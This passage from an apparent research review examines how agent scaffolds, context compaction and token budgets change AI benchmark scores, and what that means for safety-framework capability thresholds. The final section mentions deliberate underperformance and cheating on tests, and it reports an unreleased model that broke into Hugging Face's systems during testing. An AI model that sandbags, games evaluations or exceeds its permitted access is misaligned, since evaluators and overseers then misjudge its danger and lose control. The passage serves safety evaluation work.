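The effect also appears outside OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard scaffold and 97.5% with an adapter, and the ranking of the newest models depends on which scaffold is used.

There are good reasons not to expect gains of 36 to 81 points elsewhere. The baseline here is severe because it discards all private reasoning after every action. When Salle and colleagues discarded only older reasoning, just one of three models clearly lost points on PaperBench, and those agents could also consult files.

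The scoring rule also magnifies the effect. Suppose an agent takes twice as many actions as a human to complete a level, but only 1.25 times as many with better memory. Its score for the level rises from 25% to 64%, while a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would show no change. If forgetting pushes the agent past five times the human number, it loses that level and all the later ones. A point on ARC-AGI-3 therefore isn't comparable to a point on a coding test.

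The games also reward a long memory more than many real tasks would. Their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, as the foundation acknowledges, so a conclusion that was right on the first level is usually still useful on the last. When the setting changes while an agent works, old context can mislead it, as happened with the agent that filled in expense reports.

Sol has scored much higher with a different scaffold than with the better of these two. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 95.35% for Sol on the same public games where the two settings had brought it to 38.3%. With their scaffold, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They also used a higher reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80 and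 kept the better result, which accounts for some of the difference. Most of the rest must come from parts of the scaffold other than the two settings OpenAI changed.

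## Studies that swap the whole scaffold

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that differed from OpenAI's in several ways, and most published comparisons of scaffolds also change several things at once. Moving a model from Claude Code to OpenCode, for example, changes its tools, prompts and stopping rules as well as the handling of old context. The difference in score is the combined effect of all these changes, so even a large difference may have nothing to do with context. If the difference is small, context handling probably mattered little in those runs, though one change can cancel out another.

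### Dividing a score into its parts

Suppose several models each run several times under several scaffolds. The score of model *m* under scaffold *s* on run *r* is then

*y*ₘₛᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₛ + γₘₛ + εₘₛᵣ,

where μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and the scaffold effect βₛ is the scaffold's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₛ is what remains of the pair's average after subtracting μ and both effects. The last term, εₘₛᵣ, is run-to-run noise, the distance between one run and the average for its pair.

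*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists four official scores on Terminal-Bench 2 that make a small example.

| Score (%) | Terminus-2 | Terminus-KIRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Average | 65.7 | 74.8 | 70.2 |

The scaffolds' averages differ by 9 points, so their effects relative to the overall average of 70.2 are about +4.5 and −4.5. The models' averages differ by 2.9 points, so their effects are +1.4 and −1.4. With no interaction, Opus under Terminus-KIRA would score 70.2 − 1.4 + 4.5 = 73.3. It scored 74.7, so the interaction for that pair is +1.4. The other three pairs have interactions of the same size, one positive and two negative. Because of this interaction, Terminus-KIRA raised Opus's score by 11.8 points and Gemini's by 6.3, a difference of 5.5.

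An interaction is much harder to establish than an average effect, and one published score per pair is not enough to separate this one from noise. If each score had an illustrative standard error of 1.5 points, the 9-point scaffold difference would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The 5.5-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of about 6, because it combines the errors of all four scores without averaging them.

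### Large differences

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes both scores from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The paper points out that the six leading models' scores spanned only 4.9 points under the standard scaffold, about half the gap between Opus's two scores. But this was not a controlled test, and other settings may also have differed.

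*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which compares models, scaffolds and benchmarks using shared software, reports the largest gaps. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold. With the same change, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. A 34-point gap amounts to 17 tasks, and its margin of error would be about 18 points even if the two runs had used separate samples, so chance can't explain it.

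Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed this leaderboard's data for 18 models. They first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of the run, then added either the model or the scaffold to the prediction. Adding the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline. Most of the other scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

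*DeltaScience* (2026) has better statistics. It gives agents 65 private research tasks, such as reconstructing the boundary of a fusion plasma, and runs each task five times. The model HY4 averaged 38.3 points with the DSH scaffold and 27.3 with CodeBuddy, a difference of 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4). CodeBuddy ran out of time more often, but DSH was still ahead by 8.6 points among runs that finished. This second comparison is weaker because the two scaffolds finished different mixes of tasks.

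HY4 scored zero with CodeBuddy and 12.7 with DSH on 11 tasks that require specialised chemistry tools. Those tasks account for about 2 points of the 11-point overall gap. The rest is spread over simulation, design and data analysis, which suggests that no single incompatibility explains the gap.

On Terminal-Bench 2, *How good is your harness?* separates model and scaffold effects statistically and concludes that picking the best scaffold improves scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some scaffolds suit some models better than others. *Meta-Harness* (2026) lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 of 62.9% with Terminus-2 (the score in the table above), 76.4% with a scaffold found by automated search, and 81.8% with ForgeCode. The researchers who ran the automated search couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026)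 compared these gaps with the leaderboard's standard errors and found that most are too large to be noise. However, developers compete for places on this leaderboard, so the best scaffolds may be tuned to its tasks.

### Small differences

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete (their "time horizon"), tested whether its own simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one model call gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR then resampled its results many times and recomputed the time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference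 was statistically significant.

A share close to 50% means that the estimated difference is close to zero, but the true difference could still be large, because two very uncertain estimates would give the same share. METR also considered that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, but raising Opus's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. The comparison still has other problems, because GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed a user who wasn't there, since developers normally use Codex interactively, and METR described its adaptations of both products as rough.

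*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most careful test of whether differences between scaffolds are small. It ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line and no context management, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four also attempted 447 other tasks, 445 of which could be scored.

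| Tasks solved (%), larger set | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

(Two figures are two runs of the same setup. The figures for Opus cover the 391 tasks that it completed in all three scaffolds.)

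A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small, so Liu and Han used an equivalence margin. They treated two scaffolds as equivalent within 5 points if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay between −5 and +5. Eight of the twelve comparisons met this standard. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.9 to +1.2. They chose the 5-point margin after running the larger set, which is usually a weakness, but it was stricter than the 10-point margin it replaced.

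On the hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome from pass to fail or the reverse for 13% of tasks in a typical comparison. Rerunning the same setup also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

Other comparisons found similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, and each model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes HarnessTax, a Berkeley study in which switching among Claude Code, Codex and a minimal scaffold changed the success rates of seven models by only a few points.

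Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared model developers' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 private coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% with the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% with the neutral one. The small overall difference for Opus hid two larger, opposite differences. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points lower than the neutral one on 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points higher on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

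### Which models and scaffolds are in the comparison

How much of the variation in scores comes from the scaffold depends on what researchers compare. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three purpose-built scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The simplest scaffold never retried a failed command, while the fullest compressed the context, checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five existing scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, but found that the model mattered most.

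| Share of variation (%) | Terminal-Bench 2 example | Zhang and colleagues, coding | Wang and colleagues, medical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 3 | 58 |
| Scaffold | 84 | 88 | 12 |
| Interaction | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Run-to-run noise | Not separable | Not separable | 18 |

(The first two columns apply the decomposition to average scores, so their interaction includes noise. The third averages over four kinds of task.)

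Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and designed scaffolds that differed widely. This suits their argument, which is about comparable models, but it almost guarantees that the model will account for a small share of the differences in scores. Testing one strong and one weak model in two similar scaffolds would give the opposite result. DeltaScience's claim that the scaffold mattered more than the model is limited in the same way. Changing the model under a fixed scaffold moved scores by 5 or 6 points, but DeltaScience compared HY4 only with a smaller version of itself and with another model of similar strength.

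The similarity of the scaffolds can't fully explain the results, because Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent have very little in common yet scored almost the same in Liu and Han's test. The step limit may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues stopped agents after 50 steps, while Liu and Han allowed 300, and mini-SWE-agent used an average of 141 steps on the hard tasks with one model. A simple scaffold that wastes some steps does much worse when the limit is low.

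### Scaffolds that don't fit a model

Many of the largest gaps come from one model working badly with one scaffold. In Yao, Tan and colleagues' *Harness-Bench* (2026), ten models attempted 274 office and software tasks in seven scaffolds. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 with OpenCode to 25.9 with Goose. Had the model and scaffold effects been purely additive, Qwen would have scored 50.3 with Goose, so the interaction is about −24 points. Yao and colleagues traced some of the failures to Qwen using tools badly and to runs where it regained access to a tool but never did the work.

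Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. In 34 of the OpenCode runs, a single reply reached the maximum length and OpenCode ended the run, whereas Claude Code tells the model to continue. All but one of the 34 failed. When the researchers reran the affected tasks with a higher length limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which suggests that the limit mattered but isn't statistically conclusive. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, so it isn't weaker in general.

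Hermes hides its tools behind a search function to save context space. In the medical tests, turning this off raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on 12 browser tasks from 17% to 50%. More generally, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often an agent gave any answer. In eight of ten comparisons on calculation and record-search tasks, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points on the questions that an agent answered under every scaffold, while answer rates differed by up to 54 points. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model doesn't always solve the most tasks in the scaffold where it most often finishes properly.

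Poor fit probably explains much of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 34-point gaps too. Its general-purpose scaffold requires the model to write Python for every action, whereas SWE-agent has commands designed for editing software. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can also fail silently. When OpenAI removed one setting from the interface for o3 and o4-mini, several scaffolds stopped working until the researchers repaired them. Researchers who missed a fault like that would mistake it for a very large scaffold effect.

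Stronger models seem less affected by an awkward scaffold. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). This may partly explain why METR saw no clear difference between scaffolds with two leading models, although a high-scoring model also has less room to vary on tasks it nearly always solves.

### Sample size and repeated runs

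Small studies can miss a real difference or report one that isn't there. Vats and Golev ran 50 tasks once per setup. Their largest gap was 8 points in favour of OpenCode over Goose, both using MiniMax M2.5, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. The true difference could therefore be zero, or larger than DeltaScience's. Liu and Han calculate that a test on their 45 hard tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference about four times in five.

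Runs need to be repeated even on a larger set of tasks, because a single run can suggest a scaffold effect that the combined results don't support. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

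Comparing more scaffolds also widens the gap expected by chance between the best and worst scores, even if the scaffolds are equally good. For seven equal scaffolds whose scores each had a standard error of 1.5 points, the expected gap would be about 4 points. Some of the 5-point gaps in Harness-Bench, which ran each task once, could therefore be mostly noise. Yao and colleagues' own check supports this. They used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model and then tested the choices on the rest. Average scores changed by no more than 0.14 points compared with using one scaffold for every model, although the share of tasks that agents completed perfectly rose by about 2.6 points.

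None of this explains the largest gaps. DeltaScience ran every task five times, and the leaderboard's 34-point gaps are far larger than sampling noise could produce.

### Cost and success

Some of the apparent conflict between studies disappears when success and cost are considered separately. Liu and Han found that scaffolds had similar success rates but very different costs for some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, while with Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was 8%. Claude Code begins every call with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Cost also depends on the history and the number of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took so many more steps that it used the most tokens of the three. Gundlach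 and colleagues' finding that scaffolds matter more than models concerns accuracy at a given price, so it doesn't contradict Liu and Han's finding about success rates.

Vats and Golev report a far larger difference in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure is doubtful because Goose's total with Qwen 3.6 Plus works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, too few to include the instructions and history that a model needs on every turn. OpenCode's total works out to about 26,000 per turn. Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the repeated input, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. In Harness-Bench, with other models and tasks, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens as Goose.

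The first version of Arjmandi's study made this kind of error. Some providers include reused input in their token counts and others list it separately, but the paper treated them all alike. This overstated the neutral scaffold's costs by a factor of about five to eight wherever usage records were complete. The corrected figures put the neutral scaffold's cost per solved task at 1.3 to 1.6 times that of Anthropic's scaffold and 1.2 times that of OpenAI's.

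### Whether runs fill the context window

Most of these comparisons provide little evidence about compaction because it rarely happened. In Harness-Bench, scaffolds began shortening the history at 200,000 tokens, but an average run was about 22,000 tokens long. In the medical tests, agents summarised their history in 2% to 5% of runs, so summarising could explain at most that fraction of the gaps between scaffolds. This limit doesn't apply to the scaffold's other effects on context, because a scaffold also controls how much of each tool result to show and whether to keep the model's reasoning, which affect every run.

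Liu and Han's experiment includes a more direct test, because mini-SWE-agent stops when the window is full. With Qwen3.8-27B and a window of 131,000 tokens, this ended 11 of 45 attempts on the hard tasks in one run, while Claude Code and OpenCode, which use compaction, lost at most one. But mini-SWE-agent still solved 17 tasks in that run, about as many as the others. Most of the overflows happened on tasks that the model also failed in the other two scaffolds, so more room wouldn't have helped much. On the larger set, overflow ended only 18 failed attempts out of 445. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that context management added only 2.7 points at a limit of 128,000 tokens.

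Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the context does fill. They built a scaffold in which they could switch off one part at a time, and limited each call to 65,536 input tokens. The table shows how removing summaries changed the success rate.

| Change without summaries (points) | Calculations | Searching long records | Data workflows | Browser tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +1 | −12 | −4 | −39 |
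| GPT-OSS-120B | −1 | +6 | +2 | −17 |

On the browser tasks, the history overflowed in 67 of 72 runs with Qwen and 48 of 65 with GPT-OSS, and both models lost nearly all their successes (Qwen had solved 44% and GPT-OSS 18%). On the calculations, which are short, summaries made no difference. With the same models, tools and prompts, the effect ranged from none to one of the largest in this literature, depending on whether the task outgrew the limit. Researchers who compare whole scaffolds should therefore report how many runs filled the window and how many triggered compaction, because the results are hard to interpret otherwise.

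## Larger token budgets made usable by compaction

Evaluators have begun to give agents tens of millions of tokens per attempt, where a million or fewer used to be common. Runs that long can fill a context window many times, so an agent often can't use the whole budget in one continuous run unless the scaffold shortens its history.

Some simple arithmetic shows where the limit lies. Suppose each step adds *d* tokens to the history and the window holds *W*. Without compaction, the agent can take *W*/*d* steps. Each call rereads everything before it, so by the time the window is full the agent has used a total of about

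*W*² / (2*d*)

tokens. With a 200,000-token window and an illustrative 2,000 tokens per step, that is 100 steps and 10 million tokens. If the budget is 50 million, the other 40 million go unspent. If the scaffold compacts at 130,000 tokens and each compaction leaves 6,000, the context averages about 68,000 tokens, and the same budget pays for more than 700 steps.

With a million-token window, the same agent could use 250 million tokens in total before its history filled the window. But each step would use more tokens as the history grew, so a budget of 50 million tokens would last only about 220 steps. Compaction can therefore make a budget last longer even when the window has plenty of room.

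### Success as a function of tokens

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI measured how scores rise as agents use more tokens (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also included the institute's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks for an overlapping set of models. In the main experiment, every agent used a plain loop in Inspect that summarised the history once it passed 130,000 tokens.

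Each model made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. In one, the agent learned after every submission whether its answer was right, while in the other it learned only that the answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 times, but the run ended early if a judge model found that the agent kept giving the same answer.

| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
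|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

(Gains average over models and both conditions. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.)

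The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small mainly because the study raised the benchmark's largest usual budget by only 37%. Scores rose nearly as much per tenfold increase in budget as they did on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when the budget ran out. The small budget increase also explains why UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the work, reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is less certain because the study used only twelve of its problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

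HealthBench scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens for every model, long before compaction could begin, so the plateau is not evidence about compaction. Every HealthBench run without feedback ended because the agent was repeating itself, so the plateau also doesn't show that agents used 10 million tokens without improving. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback used the whole budget.

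Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. Newer models also reached higher scores at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, where scores had little relation to how new the model was. The higher scores came mostly from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens.

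Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points when the agent was told which answers were wrong and by 9 when it wasn't. A programmer can often get such feedback by running tests, but someone with an expert question usually has no answer key. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that scoring only the first or last submission lowered most results, so the curves better reflect whether a model can produce a correct answer at some point in a run than whether a user would receive one.

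### Late successes on cybersecurity tasks

The clearest gains from very large budgets come from cybersecurity. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests run alongside the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, the size McFadyen and colleagues used.

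Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If *b* is the number of tokens, then within the tested range

success ≈ *a* + *c* log₂ *b*,

so each doubling adds the same *c* percentage points. For example, a model that rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million gains about 5.4 points per doubling. The first 5.4 points cost an extra 2 million tokens, but the next 5.4 after 50 million would cost another 50 million. The average run at the institute's limit still cost only about $10, and none cost more than $60. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times.

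AISI notes that its samples are large enough to show the increase but too small to estimate success rates precisely. Later studies found similar increases. All ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' larger cyber comparison were still improving at 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found logarithmic growth and no plateau on two long simulated attacks. In the later study, however, Claude Mythos Preview leveled off at a high score on one of these attacks.

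Larger budgets may help less with defensive work. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) set spending limits in dollars, with automatic compaction on. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of offensive challenges within $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% within $2.10. When it investigated past attacks from security logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Choosing good searches seemed to matter more in these investigations than making many.

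### Why longer tasks need more tokens

A task that takes a person longer usually has more steps, and every step uses tokens. If compaction keeps the context below a fixed size, total token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

UK AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to succeed, on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relation is approximately

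*N* = *k t*^α,

where *N* is the number of tokens, *t* is the human time, *k* is a constant, and α is between 0.7 and 1.0. A task twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A budget of *B* tokens rules out tasks longer than about (*B*/*k*)^(1/α), however capable the model is. Shorter tasks still get a full attempt, so a fixed cap affects the longest ones first. The institute estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

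The fit is only a rough guide. Tasks vary a lot around the trend, and the institute's examples (thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour, billions for a week) rise faster than the formula predicts. From a minute to an hour, the examples imply roughly a thousand-fold increase, while an exponent of 1.0 gives a 60-fold one. The data also include only tasks that some model solved within its token budget. This leaves out long tasks that need more tokens, which probably makes the slope look too shallow.

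Time limits can exclude long tasks in the same way. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, asks agents to rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months to rebuild, and describes one run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Many other software benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, an unusually generous time limit that would still have stopped the 19-day run.

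A failure near the token cap can still reflect the model's limitations. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million. Some weaker agents used so many tokens on small circuits that they had little room to do more on large ones. A larger token budget also made little difference in METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5.

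### Tests that leave compaction out

UK AISI's studies used compaction throughout, so they measure the combined effect of compaction and a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues' appendices contain no comparison without compaction. The run logs could put an upper limit on its contribution, because successes before the first compaction didn't need it. Compaction could have added at most the share of successes that came afterwards. In the earlier arithmetic, an agent with a 200,000-token window overflows it at about 10 million tokens. The cyber tasks solved only beyond that point are the most likely to have depended on compaction, though that arithmetic uses an invented step size and some of the models have larger windows.

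Smaller experiments do include agents without compaction. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), more than a fifth of BrowseComp questions overflowed the model's 128,000-token window. The model scored 51.4 without context management. Summaries raised the score to as much as 60.2, with an average of 364 steps. Discarding all earlier tool calls whenever the window was nearly full raised the score to 67.6.

*AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 200 BrowseComp questions, using 128,000-token windows and allowing the managed agents up to 400 turns.

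| Questions answered correctly (%) | No management | Summary | Last five turns kept | Everything but the question discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 48.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch 30B | 48.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain, but all three beat no management for every model. To explain why, Feng and colleagues split success into the chance that the agent finishes and the chance that its answer is right if it does. Agents without management typically finished more often, but their answers were less accurate. Much of the benefit therefore came from answering with a shorter context, not just from avoiding overflow.

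The gain may be smaller on harder searches. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), discarding the history and checking answers before submitting them raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14 points on BrowseComp but by 6.8 points on a harder benchmark, where the baseline was only about 10%. The relative improvement there was still large.

The coding experiment in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* shows that agents also need enough time to benefit from compaction. With no time limit, the group with compaction and the group without it each used about 108 million tokens over 200 sessions, but the group with compaction solved more of the long tasks. Under a 45-minute limit the benefit disappeared, and agents solved 59 of 120 tasks with compaction and 63 without. Each summary took a median of 161 seconds to write.

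These sessions averaged about half a million tokens, a hundredth of the institute's cyber budget. Salle and colleagues studied longer runs but varied the compaction method and trigger, not the budget. It is therefore still unknown how much compaction contributes at tens of millions of tokens.

### One long run or several short ones

An agent that discards everything except the question effectively makes a series of short attempts. Its good results on BrowseComp suggest that one continuous run isn't always the best use of a large token budget.

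McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In practice, someone would need a way to identify the successful run. Newer models generally benefited less from splitting the budget, and three of them did better with one long run on FrontierMath.

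Splitting a token budget across several attempts works only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten shorter runs overtook a single long run only when the total budget reached 23 million to 30 million tokens. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) made a similar comparison with much smaller budgets, testing Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks and a single agent revising its work solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the independent attempts solved 78% and the revising agent solved 93%.

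Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, looked for the point at which a long run stops being worthwhile. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes, and rated the best solution at each budget on the Elo scale used in chess. Independent attempts provide an exact baseline. If attempts are equally good on average, the best of *n* beats the best of *m* with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), which corresponds to an Elo difference of

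400 log₁₀(*n*/*m*).

Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points. At small budgets, several agents improved faster than this by building on their earlier work. After the first few compactions, they improved no faster than independent attempts would have, and often more slowly.

On one packing problem, Kimi K2.7 reached this point at 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The best session length varied between problems, and Liu and colleagues could not predict it from an agent's average performance on similar problems.

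They consider context management a significant problem in long runs, but they didn't compare agents with and without compaction. Another possible cause they suggest is that an agent commits early to one approach and keeps refining it when it should try another. Starting a new session would help in either case, so the advantage of three sessions can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

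## Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

The size of a token budget matters most when a developer uses the score to decide whether a model is dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must have safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" cybersecurity capability. It must halt development of a model with "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Neither requirement applies to a model below both thresholds, so a test with a weak scaffold can lead the company to wrongly place a model below a threshold and skip the precautions it should have taken.

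### From a low score to a claim about the model

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If the model stays below these scores, an internal group of OpenAI leaders may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for more evidence, such as testing by outside experts, and it considers all the available evidence rather than relying on the scores alone.

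Write τ for the trigger score. A test measures *f*(*m*, *s*, *b*, *T*), the model's score with one scaffold and one budget. The danger depends on the best score that someone could get with any scaffold and budget within their reach. Call the difference between that best score and the measured one the elicitation gap, δ. The model is below the threshold only if

*f*(*m*, *s*, *b*, *T*) + δ + ε < τ,

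where ε allows for sampling error, and the tasks must also resemble the real danger. Evaluators can calculate ε, but they can't observe δ directly. If their agent stops when its context window is full, or runs out of tokens halfway through an attack, δ may be larger than the score itself. A high score is easier to interpret, because a better scaffold can't undo a success. The main exception is a success that the model got by cheating.

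Developers sometimes infer that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one they have judged safe if the new model scores lower on general benchmarks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends prompting both models in the same way, but the same scaffold can still favour one of them. In Fan and colleagues' test with the smallest context window and no context management, the largest Nemotron model scored below the smallest. A developer that had judged the smallest model safe could have cleared the largest on that basis, although the largest did far better once the scaffold managed its context.

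Other assessments test one skill that experts consider the main obstacle to an attack, or simulate much of an attack. A simulation is closer to the real danger, but its length makes it more likely to fill the context window or use up the budget. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects limited ability or something else, such as refusals or deliberate underperformance. Context overflow is another possible cause they should check. The Forum also says that a longer context length might not require additional testing in some cases. That may be reasonable for a test of biology knowledge, but agents whose runs fill the window should be retested.

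Underestimating a model's capabilities can matter well before its release. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what it could do. The mistake may not have come from a weak scaffold, but it shows how a capability estimate can determine which safeguards a model gets.

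### What the frameworks require

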